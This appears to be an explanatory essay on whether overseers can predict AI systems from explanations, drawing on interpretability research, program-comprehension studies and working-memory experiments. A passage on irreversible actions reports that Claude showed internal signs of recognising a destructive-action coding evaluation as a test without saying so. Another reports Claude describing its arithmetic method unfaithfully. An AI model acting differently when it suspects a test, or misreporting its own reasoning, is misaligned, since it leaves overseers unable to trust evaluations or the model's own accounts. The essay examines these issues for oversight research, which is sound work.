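# Can Human Overseers Predict What an AI System Will Do from Its Explanation?

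## What does it mean to predict an AI system from its explanation?

Many AI systems cannot be understood by inspecting them directly, and a large research field tries to explain what they do. One practical use of an explanation, which researchers can test, is to help someone predict what the system will do on inputs they have not yet seen. This matters most to an overseer, the person responsible for judging whether the system's behaviour is acceptable. Below, the system is called the target model, and whoever predicts its behaviour is called the predictor, which may be the overseer, a volunteer in an experiment or another AI model.

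Suppose a bank's loan model rejects an applicant who earns 28,000 a year and has never defaulted, with the explanation "income too low". An overseer must then predict from that explanation whether the model will approve the next applicant, who earns 60,000 and defaulted on a loan last year.

The explanation doesn't settle this, even if it is true. Suppose the bank uses one of two models. An income-only model approves anyone who earns at least 40,000. A points model subtracts 30,000 from the applicant's income for a recent default and approves if at least 40,000 is left.

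| Applicant | Income-only model | Points model |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000, no default | refuse | refuse |
| 60,000, no default | approve | approve |
| 60,000, recent default | approve | refuse |

"Income too low" accurately describes the reason for the original refusal under either model, and it gives decent grounds for expecting an approval at 60,000 with a clean record. If the applicant has a default on file, the two models give different decisions, and the explanation gives no reason to choose one over the other. Under the points model, 60,000 is too low for someone with a default, so that refusal could carry the same explanation. An overseer who guesses "refuse" because banks dislike defaults may well be right, but would have made the same guess without the explanation.

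*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which tests language models' accounts of their own answers, would call the case of the applicant with the default "unsimulatable", because the explanation entails no output for it. It can be hard to tell whether a case is unsimulatable. In one of the paper's examples, an explanation implied that you can tell whether one animal outlives another by comparing lifespans. Some annotators thought this covered the question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" because the same method applies, but others thought it didn't because the explanation gave neither animal's lifespan. The researchers therefore asked annotators a narrower question, whether the explanation logically entails an answer.

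The loan example is simplified but close to practice. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features of the applicant, including the number of late payments. FICO gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods on people in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, including LIME, a widely used attribution method. LIME takes a single input, samples variations around it, and fits a simple weighted sum to the target model's outputs on them. The largest weights become the explanation, which holds only for inputs close to the original. The applicant earning 28,000 fails with or without a default, so an attribution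 could put almost no weight on defaults even if the bank uses the points model. Lipton gives a similar warning about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Moving one pixel may produce a very different map.

An explanation can also be a rule. The Anchor method searches for conditions under which the target model will very probably give the same output again, such as "refuse if income is under 40,000". The overseer can at least see when a rule applies. This one doesn't cover someone earning 60,000, so the overseer can't use it to predict the model's output for that person.

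Language models can also explain their own answers in words, which researchers call self-explanation. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, illustrate several forms with a model that predicts whether a customer will buy a product. The customer describes the product in a review as expensive but of high quality and very useful. The model might list those three phrases as the ones that mattered, or state that it would have predicted no purchase if the review had read "expensive and not very useful". It might also write out its steps, weighing one negative against two positives and concluding that the customer will buy. Reasoning text that comes before the answer is called a chain of thought. Agarwal and colleagues count it as a self-explanation, but the answer can depend on a chain of thought and cannot depend on an account written afterwards.

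Explanations can also come from a model's internals instead of from what the model writes. Concept-based methods map internal computations to concepts that a person can recognise (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*). A newer method produces prose. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn the target model's internal numbers into text, and another copy to rebuild the numbers from that text. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the better the text scores. These readings can be wrong. For example, one reading included the false claim that the input contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since reduced the number of false claims, though they found that extended training can make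 the readings worse for some auditing tasks.

No kind of explanation is best in every respect. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that attributions are fairly easy to read but take a lot of computation for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, while analyses of internal mechanisms mostly require an expert reader. Self-explanations take little computation and anyone can read them, but it is hard to know whether they are true.

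### Prediction and tracing

The standard tests of prediction come from two tasks defined in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. The person succeeds by predicting that output correctly, even if the output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say how the input would have to change for the model to produce a different output. For the refused applicant, the answer would be "a higher income", although the person could not tell from the explanation how much higher.

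Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They reversed the counterfactual task so that the experimenter changes the input and the person predicts the new output, which is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent edits. Later work has largely kept this form. The loan question uses it too, since the experimenter takes a refused file, raises the income to 60,000, adds a default, and asks the person to predict the new decision.

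Lipton had already used the same word for a stricter standard, that a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in "reasonable" time. Lipton concedes that what counts as reasonable is subjective, but human capacity is limited enough that the ambiguity covers only several orders of magnitude. By this standard, a linear model with enough features is less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree can be enormous while the path from its root to any one answer stays short, so Lipton suggests that the standard may have two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single output.

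Programmers call this step-by-step process "tracing". Both loan models pass Lipton's test if the person has pencil and paper. A language model with billions of parameters fails it, and even much smaller models are too large to trace in working memory. But prediction doesn't require tracing. A clerk who has watched the loan model for years might foresee most of its refusals without knowing any of its weights. Tracing can also add little ability to predict. Someone who works through a 200-term sum by hand gets the right output for that applicant, but learns roughly what running the model would have shown. To say anything about the next applicant, they need to have noticed a pattern along the way.

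### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be convincing without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The judge can't tell whether the explanation is faithful by reading it more carefully because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanation wouldn't need one.

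Simulatability is a separate property from plausibility and faithfulness. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path computes a rough approximation of the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which is a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Someone who believed it could still predict the model's answer to the next sum, because both methods normally give the right total, but they could predict it just as well without the explanation. The difference between the methods would show only when the model makes a mistake. An error in the rough approximation could put the answer out by ten, and nobody would expect that particular error from reading about carrying.

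Researchers disagree about how closely prediction and faithfulness are tied. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, base their measure on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In their example, a model assesses two patients for heart disease and gives different answers, although the patients differ only in age. A faithful explanation should mention age, and an observer who read it would then expect the answer to change. Poché and colleagues instead treat simulatability as a measure of usefulness, and contrast it with faithfulness, which they consider an internal property of the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses simulatability to measure usefulness.

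Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against inferring faithfulness from how well users perform. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly get better at telling good outputs from bad, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided. That example is about spotting errors, but the addition case makes much the same point about predicting outputs. So the principle of Mayne and colleagues seems reasonable if it means expecting faithful explanations to help people predict the model, but much weaker if it is used to infer from successful prediction that an explanation is faithful.

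Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader predict the system. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that it may be too technical for the reader to use. It may also leave out what the reader needs, as "income too low" does. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means it will differ from the model on some inputs. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs, instead of asking whether it is faithful.

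It is difficult to measure whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, because nobody can observe that reasoning directly. Researchers use proxies instead. In one, they cut a chain of thought short and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on the rest of the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, finds that such proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. It counts faithfulness as an open validation problem.

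### Why not just run the model?

For a single loan file, the overseer could skip the explanation and run the model on it, which takes little effort and is more reliable than guessing. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept that many systems need no explanation, either because errors do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. One of their examples is sorting mail by postal code.

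The difficulty comes with systems that nobody can test completely. A loan form with twenty yes-or-no questions allows just over a million different sets of answers, and a bank could run them all overnight. Nobody can list every possible input to a language model. Doshi-Velez and Kim note more generally that for complex tasks no one can write down every scenario in which a system may fail. The overseer has to choose which inputs to try, and choosing well already requires some idea of where the model will misbehave. Trying an input once may also reveal little about what the model will do later. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model can give different outputs to an identical input, and that deleting a comma can change the answer.

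Some actions also can't be undone. If an AI agent has permission to delete files, overseers who wait to see how it handles an ambiguous instruction may lose important files. Developers do test agents in simulated settings first, but a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. Anthropic applied its text readings to a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files. The readings showed signs that the model had represented the situation as a test 16% of the time, although it never mentioned this in its output. In real conversations the figure was below 1%. The readings are sometimes wrong, so the exact numbers deserve caution, but the gap is wide enough to make good behavior in a simulated test less reassuring.

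### How far the comparison with code goes

For decades, programmers have faced a similar problem when they inherit someone else's software and must work out what it will do before they change it. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (Heinonen, Lehtelä et al., 2022) reviewed 187 studies of how programmers do this, published between 1977 and 2020. The central idea in these studies is the mental model, a person's internal picture of what a system is and how it works, which lets them reason about, predict and explain its behaviour. The comparison seems sound on the human side, because an overseer with an explanation is trying to build the same kind of model, with the same kind of memory and the same need for practice.

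The comparison with programming is much weaker when it comes to the system itself. A programmer has the full source code, which people wrote partly so that other people could read it, with named variables and functions that have purposes. If the loan overseer could have opened the points model's source and found a line subtracting 30,000 for a recent default, they could have answered the question about the second applicant in seconds.

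The developer of a language model also has every number in the complete system, but nobody chose those numbers individually or labelled them. Anthropic explains that models like Claude learn their own strategies during training, and that even the developers don't understand these strategies at first. The circuit-tracing method behind the addition example recovered only a fraction of the total computation, even on short, simple prompts. Understanding what it recovered took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of tens of words.

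## How do programmers build a mental model of unfamiliar code?

A programmer who takes over someone else's code can see every line, but still has to build a mental model for predicting what the program will do. Researchers proposed several theories of how programmers do this, mostly between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. The theories differ mainly on whether programmers start with the individual lines or with a guess about what the whole program is for.

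The theories are easiest to compare on a single example. This ten-line Python program goes through a bank's loans and prints two numbers.

```
 1  def arrears_report(loans):
 2      total = 0
 3      count = 0
 4      largest = 0
 5      for loan in loans:
 6          if loan.missed > 2:
 7              total = total + loan.balance
 8              count = count + 1
 9          largest = max(largest, loan.balance)
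10      print(total / count, largest)
```

The indentation shows which lines belong together. Lines 6 to 9 deal with one loan at a time. Lines 7 and 8 run only if the borrower has missed more than two payments, but line 9, which keeps the larger of two numbers, runs for every loan. If the bank has a loan of 2,000 with three missed payments, one of 4,000 with four, and one of 9,000 with none, the program prints 3,000 (the average balance of the two late loans) and 9,000 (the largest balance of any loan). A careless reader who thought line 9 ran only for late loans might have predicted 3,000 and 4,000.

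### Starting from the lines

Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, proposed that programmers understand code from the bottom up. A programmer recognises what a group of lines does, remembers that instead of the lines themselves, and combines these remembered groups, called chunks, into larger ones until they account for the whole program.

In the loan program, a programmer summarizes lines 2 to 4 as "start everything at zero", lines 7 and 8 as "add up and count the late loans", and line 9 as "keep the largest balance so far". Lines 5 to 9 then form a bigger chunk, "go through the loans, totalling the late ones and tracking the largest". Adding line 10 gives the purpose of the program. A programmer who does this thoroughly gets line 9 right, because they have to decide which chunk it belongs to.

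Shneiderman and Mayer's main evidence is a memory experiment. Seventy-nine people, from non-programmers to experienced professionals, tried to memorise two programs of about 20 lines, one of them with its lines shuffled. The non-programmers did about equally badly on both. The professionals did badly on the shuffled program but very well on the intact one. When they made mistakes on the intact program, such as swapping two lines or renaming a variable throughout, their version still did the same thing. They seem to have remembered the meaning and rewritten the code from it. But remembering a program isn't the same as predicting its output, and Shneiderman and Mayer accepted that recall needed more validation as a measure of comprehension.

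Experiments gave mixed results on whether dividing a program by purpose helps readers, as it should if they build chunks. Among 30 students of one low-level language, the average comprehension score was 89.5 for a program divided by purpose, 77.3 for an undivided version and 67.9 for one divided arbitrarily, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among 39 students of another low-level language, the version divided by purpose had the lowest average, though the differences weren't significant. Shneiderman and Mayer attributed this partly to teaching that had neglected subroutines.

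Their experiment on comments is closer to the problem of explaining an AI system. Sixty students had to modify a 26-line program. Half of them had a five-line description of the whole program at the top, while the others had many small comments, each describing the next line or two. The students with the overall description did better on all but the easiest modification and remembered more of the code. Perhaps they did better because they didn't have to build the largest chunk themselves. But they may also have learned from the description what to look for, which would fit a theory in which readers start with an idea of the whole program and work down to the details.

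### Starting from a guess

In 1983, Ruven Brooks published a theory of how programmers understand unfamiliar code. As Tiemens (1989) summarizes it in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, readers guess what a program is for as soon as they learn anything about it, often from its name alone. They break this guess into more specific ones until they have guesses they can check in the code. Then they look for beacons, visible details that signal a particular operation. For example, a pair of loops that compares and swaps values is a beacon for sorting.

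A top-down reader of the loan program sees the name "arrears_report" and guesses that it summarises overdue loans. Such a report would probably give the typical debt and the largest, so the reader looks for an average and a maximum. The division on line 10 is a beacon for the average, and "max" on line 9 is one for the maximum. The reader confirms both guesses within seconds and predicts an average of 3,000 and a maximum of 4,000, without noticing that line 9 also covers borrowers who pay on time.

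Brooks's theory does allow for guesses to fail. Von Mayrhauser and Vans (1995), in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, list three ways this can happen. The reader may find no code that fits the guess, find one piece of code that fits two different guesses, or find code that no guess explains. None of these would alert the reader of the loan program, because the wrong account of line 9 is based on exactly the same code as the right one. Even when something doesn't fit, Tiemens writes, readers can rarely think of many alternatives, so they will probably keep reinterpreting the code to suit the guess they already have.

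According to O'Brien's *Software Comprehension* (2003), Brooks never formally tested the theory, though other researchers later found support for it. In the best-known test of beacons, Susan Wiedenbeck asked programmers to study a program briefly and then recall it. Tiemens reports that experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the others. Novices recalled 13% and 30%, perhaps because they tended to remember the start of the program and many of the beacons were deep inside it. This is decent evidence that experts pay special attention to beacons, but it doesn't show that they started with a guess, because someone reading from the bottom up could notice the same lines.

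A purely top-down theory also doesn't easily explain how beginners in a field understand code, since they don't know enough to make a useful guess. O'Brien cites experiments by Teresa Shaft in which programmers put a lot of effort into reading from the bottom up even in fields they knew well.

### What the code does and what it is for

Nancy Pennington asked which of two kinds of understanding a programmer forms first. Her account draws on research into how people read stories. A reader remembers the text and also builds a picture of the events it describes. Similarly, a programmer may have a program model of what executes and in what order, and a situation model of what the code is for in the outside world. For the loan program, the program model contains loops and running totals, and the situation model contains borrowers and debts.

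Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, tested 80 professional programmers on eight 15-line programs. The programmers studied each program for a total of four and a half minutes and answered yes-or-no questions from memory. The table gives the programmers' error rates, along with questions of the same kinds about the loan program.

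| Subject of the question | Example from the loan program | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| A single operation | Does "total" start at zero? | 15% |
| Order of execution | Does line 9 run for a loan with no missed payments? | 21% |
| How values affect each other | Does "count" affect the second number printed? | 28% |
| Conditions at a given point | Can "count" still be zero at line 10? | 30% |
| Purpose | Does the program work out an average? | 34% |

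Guessing would give 50% wrong answers, so the programmers had learned some information of every kind, but they knew most about individual operations and their order. A memory test supported this. Pennington showed the programmers single lines and timed how quickly they recognised them, to test whether they had grouped the code by order of execution or by programming plans. Plans are stock fragments that experienced programmers know, such as a running total. In the loan program, lines 2 and 3 run one after the other, while lines 2 and 7 belong to the same running total. The programmers recognised a line about a tenth of a second faster after a line from the same stretch of execution than after a line from the same plan. The gap was more than twice as large among those with the best comprehension scores.

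Pennington had expected the opposite result. The 15-line fragments may have favoured bottom-up reading because they gave readers little basis for guessing the purpose of the code. So she brought back the 40 programmers with the highest and lowest scores to study a 200-line program that a firm used to allocate space for cables in buildings. After 45 minutes, they again made the fewest errors on order of execution, and 57% of the statements in their written summaries described procedure, while 13% described purpose.

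After they spent up to 30 minutes modifying the program, the pattern reversed. They did best on questions about the program's purpose and how values affect each other, and worse on order of execution. Pennington suspects that the modification task caused this more than the extra time did, because the change was larger among programmers who had to think aloud. That seems plausible, but no group had the extra time without the task, so the experiment can't really separate the two.

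The two models answer different prediction questions. The program model is enough to say whether line 9 runs for a given loan. The situation model is better for asking whether a manager could use the report to work out how much the late borrowers owe altogether. (They couldn't, because it gives an average without saying how many late borrowers there are.)

Some predictions need both models. Suppose every borrower is up to date one month. Someone with only a situation model would probably expect a report showing no arrears, but the program crashes. To predict the crash, they have to translate "up to date" into "no loan passes the test on line 6", and then see that "count" stays at zero and line 10 tries to divide by it. Pennington's *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986), the final report on the project, found that the best readers translated in this way, explicitly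 linking the program text to the real-world objects it dealt with, while the weakest tended to stay at one level or the other.

After the first 45 minutes with the longer program, even the stronger group had an error rate of about 40%, corrected for guessing, and the weaker group's was about 60%. Neither group could look at the code while answering, so they might have done much better at work, where they could. Some of those who thought aloud seemed confident in their understanding, which is more worrying, but Pennington noted this only in passing and didn't measure it.

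### Switching between levels

To study how readers form and revise individual guesses about code, Stanley Letovsky recorded professional programmers thinking aloud as they worked out a program. *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987) classifies their questions and their guesses, which Letovsky called conjectures. A "how" conjecture is about how the program achieves a goal, such as deciding that a loan is late. A "what" conjecture is about what something is, such as whether "missed" counts payments or days. A "why" conjecture is about the reason for a design choice. Some conjectures were wild guesses, while the programmers were almost certain of others.

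The careless reader would avoid the mistake by asking why line 9 is outside the condition. The bank may want to know its largest loan of any kind, or the programmer may have got the indentation wrong. Readers can't tell which from the ten lines, but anyone who asks the question has already noticed what line 9 does.

As O'Brien points out, "how" questions lead from an expectation down to the code, while "what" and "why" questions lead from the code up to its purpose. The programmers Letovsky studied asked all three, and he concluded that readers are opportunistic and follow whichever clues they come across. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) warn that readers can misunderstand a program when they rely on purely local clues. The average in the loan program depends on lines 2, 3, 7, 8 and 10, and someone who reads only line 10 can't tell that the average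 leaves out most of the bank's customers.

Von Mayrhauser and Vans combined these ideas into an integrated model, in which readers build a program model, a situation model and a top-down account, and may switch between them at any time. Someone reading code line by line might recognise a beacon for sorting, guess that the code sorts something, and look for more evidence. If they find code they don't recognise, they go back to reading line by line. In the loan program, a top-down reader who was misled by the indentation of line 9 would trace what happens to a loan with no missed payments, correct the program model, and reconsider what the second number is for.

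Von Mayrhauser and Vans developed this theory by observing programmers at work on large software, and it is probably the most realistic of the theories. But it is also the hardest to refute, because if readers can switch at any time, almost any order of reading fits it. The theory would be more informative if it predicted when readers abandon a guess.

### How well the evidence supports the theories

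The review by Heinonen and colleagues supports parts of all these theories and doesn't favor any one of them. Many studies had observed programmers forming hypotheses about whole programs and single elements. Programmers used beacons, which the review calls indicators, to form expectations as well as to confirm them. They read both top down and bottom up, and those who knew the subject area read more from the top down. This suggests that much of the old dispute came from studying different readers in different situations. Pennington's participants were reading code that was new to them, where starting from the bottom up makes most sense.

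Heinonen and colleagues also found that programmers don't always check what they infer from indicators, and that misleading indicators can leave them with a false understanding of the code, as happened to the careless reader of the loan program.

According to the review, researchers haven't agreed on what it means to understand a program, and they define their main concepts poorly. Many studies don't build on earlier results, and a large share used no theoretical concepts. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, most participants were students, and many of the programs were in older languages such as BASIC, Fortran or Pascal. Von Mayrhauser and Vans had already complained in 1995 that the evidence came from small programs. Among the experiments they surveyed, only one used more than 40,000 lines of code and two used between 900 and 40,000. The general findings about hypotheses and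 beacons seem fairly reliable, since they recur across many studies. More specific claims, such as which mental model programmers form first in a large modern system, are much less certain.

### From code to explanations of AI

If overseers read explanations the way programmers read code, an explanation of an AI system mostly gives them a hypothesis, as a function name or a comment does for a programmer. Overseers who don't test that hypothesis may keep a wrong mental model for a long time. This is an inference, because the programmers in these studies were trying to understand ordinary software.

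For instance, an overseer who accepts the bank's explanation "income too low" and then looks only at other refused applicants with low incomes will find it confirmed every time. To find out whether defaults also matter, they would have to think of testing an applicant with a high income and a recent default.

A programmer who guesses wrong about what a program does may suspect the mistake when the guess doesn't explain some of the code. An overseer who has only the AI system's explanation lacks this check, because they can't see what the explanation leaves out.

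## How much can a person trace step by step?

Programmers can check a guess about what code does by tracing it on a particular input. The program below is short enough to trace without writing anything down. Its first two lines define an operation, f, that subtracts the second number it is given from the first.

```
1  def f(x, y):
2      return x - y
3  a = 9 - 2
4  print(f(a, f(8, a)))
```

The program prints 6. Line 3 sets "a" to 7. Line 4 calls f twice, and the reader has to start with the inner call, which subtracts 7 from 8 to get 1. The outer call then subtracts that 1 from 7 to get 6.

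The arithmetic is easy, but while doing it the reader has to remember the value of "a", that an outer subtraction still lacks its second number, and that "x" stands for 8 in the inner use and 7 in the outer one. Someone who puts the 1 in the wrong place gets -6. People hold these details in working memory, which keeps a small number of items available for a short time.

### How many values people can hold

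Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, ran four experiments on how working memory limits tracing. They recruited 15 people online for each experiment, checked that the participants could trace simple Python programs, and told them not to use pen and paper.

In the first experiment, participants saw ten lines such as "x = 4" for two seconds each, then had to give the value of every variable in a random order. They got an average of 6.5 right when the names were single letters and 7.2 when the names were common nouns, which wasn't a significant difference. The values were single digits, so lucky guesses can account for less than half a correct answer on average. Scores varied a lot, and five of the 15 participants averaged nine or more with both kinds of name.

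Seven is more than many psychologists would expect. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports that researchers have revised the classic estimate of about seven chunks down to about four, and that people lose items after 15 to 20 seconds unless they rehearse them. The questions began about 20 seconds after the first pair, so participants were probably repeating the pairs to themselves. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that people recall only about three chunks when experimenters prevent silent rehearsal.

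The second experiment added arithmetic. Participants worked through 11-line programs, seeing only one line at a time. They might see "x = 3 + 4", type 7, and then see "t = x - 1" with the first line gone. Each run ended at the first wrong answer, which came at line 7.9 on average (counting a perfect run as line 12). Crichton and colleagues convert this into a capacity of 5.9 values. The drop from 6.5 wasn't statistically significant, but with so few participants the experiment could easily have missed a real drop.

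Participants made 101 mistakes. In 53 of them, the wrong answer matched what they would have got by swapping the values of two variables. The researchers attributed the other 48 to faulty calculation. The typical calculation error came at line 3 or 4, while the typical swap came at line 7, when there were six earlier variables to keep apart. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because a random slip is more likely to look like a swap when there are more variables.

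Still, memory research gives reason to expect swaps. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) ran two experiments with 20 students each. The students studied lists of two to eight words, then chose the word that had been in a particular position. They made more mistakes on longer lists, but they nearly always chose another word from the same list rather than a new one. They remembered which words they had seen but lost track of their positions. Someone tracing a program would probably find a swap harder to notice than a forgotten value, because they would still have a number to continue with.

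### Top to bottom or on demand

Programmers can normally look back at the code, so the third experiment showed participants the whole program. It blurred each line's calculation unless the mouse was on it, which let the researchers record what people read and in what order. In 45% of trials, participants traced linearly, starting at the top as a computer would. In the other 55% they traced on demand, starting from the last line and looking up each variable when they needed it. Nine of the 12 people whose results counted used the same strategy at least 70% of the time.

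On-demand tracers returned to each line an average of 1.37 more times than linear tracers did. Crichton and colleagues count these returns as memory errors. That seems fair when someone has forgotten what they were supposed to be adding, but people may also go back on purpose because looking again is easier than memorising. The figure doesn't measure wrong answers.

On-demand tracing probably takes more memory because the person keeps stopping halfway through one calculation to start another. Consistent with this, on-demand tracers returned to a line that combined other variables an average of 2.1 more times than to a line that set a number. For linear tracers, the difference was 0.63.

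Nested function calls force every reader to work like this. In the four-line program, the reader has to finish the inner subtraction before the outer one, while remembering the outer one and which of its numbers is missing. If the inner f contained another f, the reader would have two unfinished subtractions to remember. A computer stores its unfinished calls in a list known as the call stack, but a person has to remember them or find their place in the code again.

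The fourth experiment split the calculation into functions, which participants viewed one at a time by clicking on their names. In 54% of trials, people still traced linearly, meaning they didn't start with the function that gave the final answer, but linear tracers no longer had significantly fewer returns than the others. Crichton and colleagues were bewildered that so many people clicked through the functions in no obvious order and put the answer together at the end. The screen may have encouraged this, since it didn't show which function used which.

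These programs were random arithmetic. Experienced programmers would probably hold more of a realistic program in memory, because they can store a familiar fragment as one chunk.

### Counting the values in a small model

Some AI models are small enough to trace in the same way. Suppose a bank could use any of three models to assess an applicant who earns 52,000, has 7,000 in other debts, has missed one payment, and has held the same job for three years.

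The first is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. In this example, the applicant earns at least 40,000, so the next question is whether they have missed any payments. They have, so the next question is whether they have been in their job for at least two years. They have, so the model approves the loan. The person tracing it makes three comparisons and never has to remember a calculated value. They only need to keep their place in the tree, which they can do with a finger on the diagram.

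The second is a linear model with eight terms. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and approves the loan if the total is at least 50.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 52 | 2 | 104 | 104 |
| Years in job | 3 | 4 | 12 | 116 |
| Years at address | 5 | 3 | 15 | 131 |
| Savings (thousands) | 6 | 5 | 30 | 161 |
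| Loan requested (thousands) | 9 | -4 | -36 | 125 |
| Other debts (thousands) | 7 | -6 | -42 | 83 |
| Missed payments | 1 | -25 | -25 | 58 |
| Credit cards | 3 | -2 | -6 | 52 |

This takes eight multiplications, seven additions and a comparison. Someone who adds each product to a running total as they go has to keep at most two numbers in mind, but someone who does all the multiplications first has to remember eight products, which is more than most people can manage.

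The third model is a small neural network. Each of the three units in its first layer computes its own weighted sum of income and debts and replaces a negative result with zero. The first unit computes 2 × 52 - 8 × 7 = 48. The second computes 9 × 7 - 2 × 52 = -41, which becomes 0. The third computes 3 × 52 - 20 × 7 = 16. This takes 12 operations, fewer than the linear model, but the person has to hold four values at once, because they must remember the first two results while working out both products for the third.

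A person has to remember more in the second layer, because every unit there uses all the results from the first. While working on the second of three units, they have to remember the three results from the first layer, one finished result from the second, a running total and a new product. The table shows the most values a careful person would have to remember at once, assuming the weights and the applicant's details stay in view.

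| Model | Operations | Most values held at once |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, three questions | 3 | 0 |
| Eight-term linear model, adding as you go | 16 | 2 |
| Eight-term linear model, multiplying first | 16 | 8 |
| One layer of three units | 12 | 4 |
| Two layers of three units | 30 | 6 |
| Two layers of four units | 48 | 8 |

If people can hold six or seven values in memory, the largest network they can trace unaided has about two layers of three or four units. Many would probably reach their limit sooner, because the numbers here are larger than those in the experiments and multiplication is harder than addition. The limit for decision trees is different, because a longer path takes more time and allows more mistakes but doesn't add values to remember.

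### Tracing small models in practice

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to each trace a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a yes or no) and a small neural network. They analysed the results of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. The models had between two and five input features with no real-world meaning, so participants couldn't guess the output from general knowledge. Participants first worked out the model's output on one input. Then the researchers changed one of the input values slightly and asked for the new output, without giving participants space to redo the calculation.

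| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get each question right 50% of the time and both right about 25% of the time. People could clearly trace the trees, though almost a quarter got the first question wrong on a task that needed very little memory. For the neural network, their results on the changed input could be explained by chance.

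Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model performed. In one of their trees, a path with five branches took 17 operations and a path with ten took 32, because each branch meant looking up a value, checking whether the path had ended, and making a comparison. Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. Slack and colleagues report in their summary that accuracy fell as operations rose, but that trend was clear only for the trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. The experiment had no trees or regressions of that size, so the results don't show whether the cause was the number of operations or the type of model.

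### Does it help to see the weights?

People don't always do the calculation, even when they have everything they need for it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to guess the prices a model would predict for New York apartments. The simpler of their two models added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000, so it predicted $840,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet.

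In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw either no model or one of four versions of a model that predicted apartment prices. The versions used two or eight features and either showed or hid the weights. The researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models predicted almost the same price, so that only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed the model's prediction for each new apartment, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The version of the paper published in 2021 reports the average results.

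| Version | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Own estimate for an overpriced apartment |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights shown | $132,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, weights shown | $261,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $1.25 million |

Showing the weights helped people predict the two-feature model, but those who saw all eight weights did worst. A repeat with 750 people and lower prices showed the same pattern. Even the best group was far less accurate than a calculator would have been. The researchers rounded the predictions to the nearest $100,000, but that can explain an error of at most $50,000, so many participants were probably estimating by eye.

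The last column covers whether people noticed the model's mistakes. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million because it weighted bathrooms so heavily. The apartment had no true price, but the model almost certainly overvalued it. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its price than people who couldn't.

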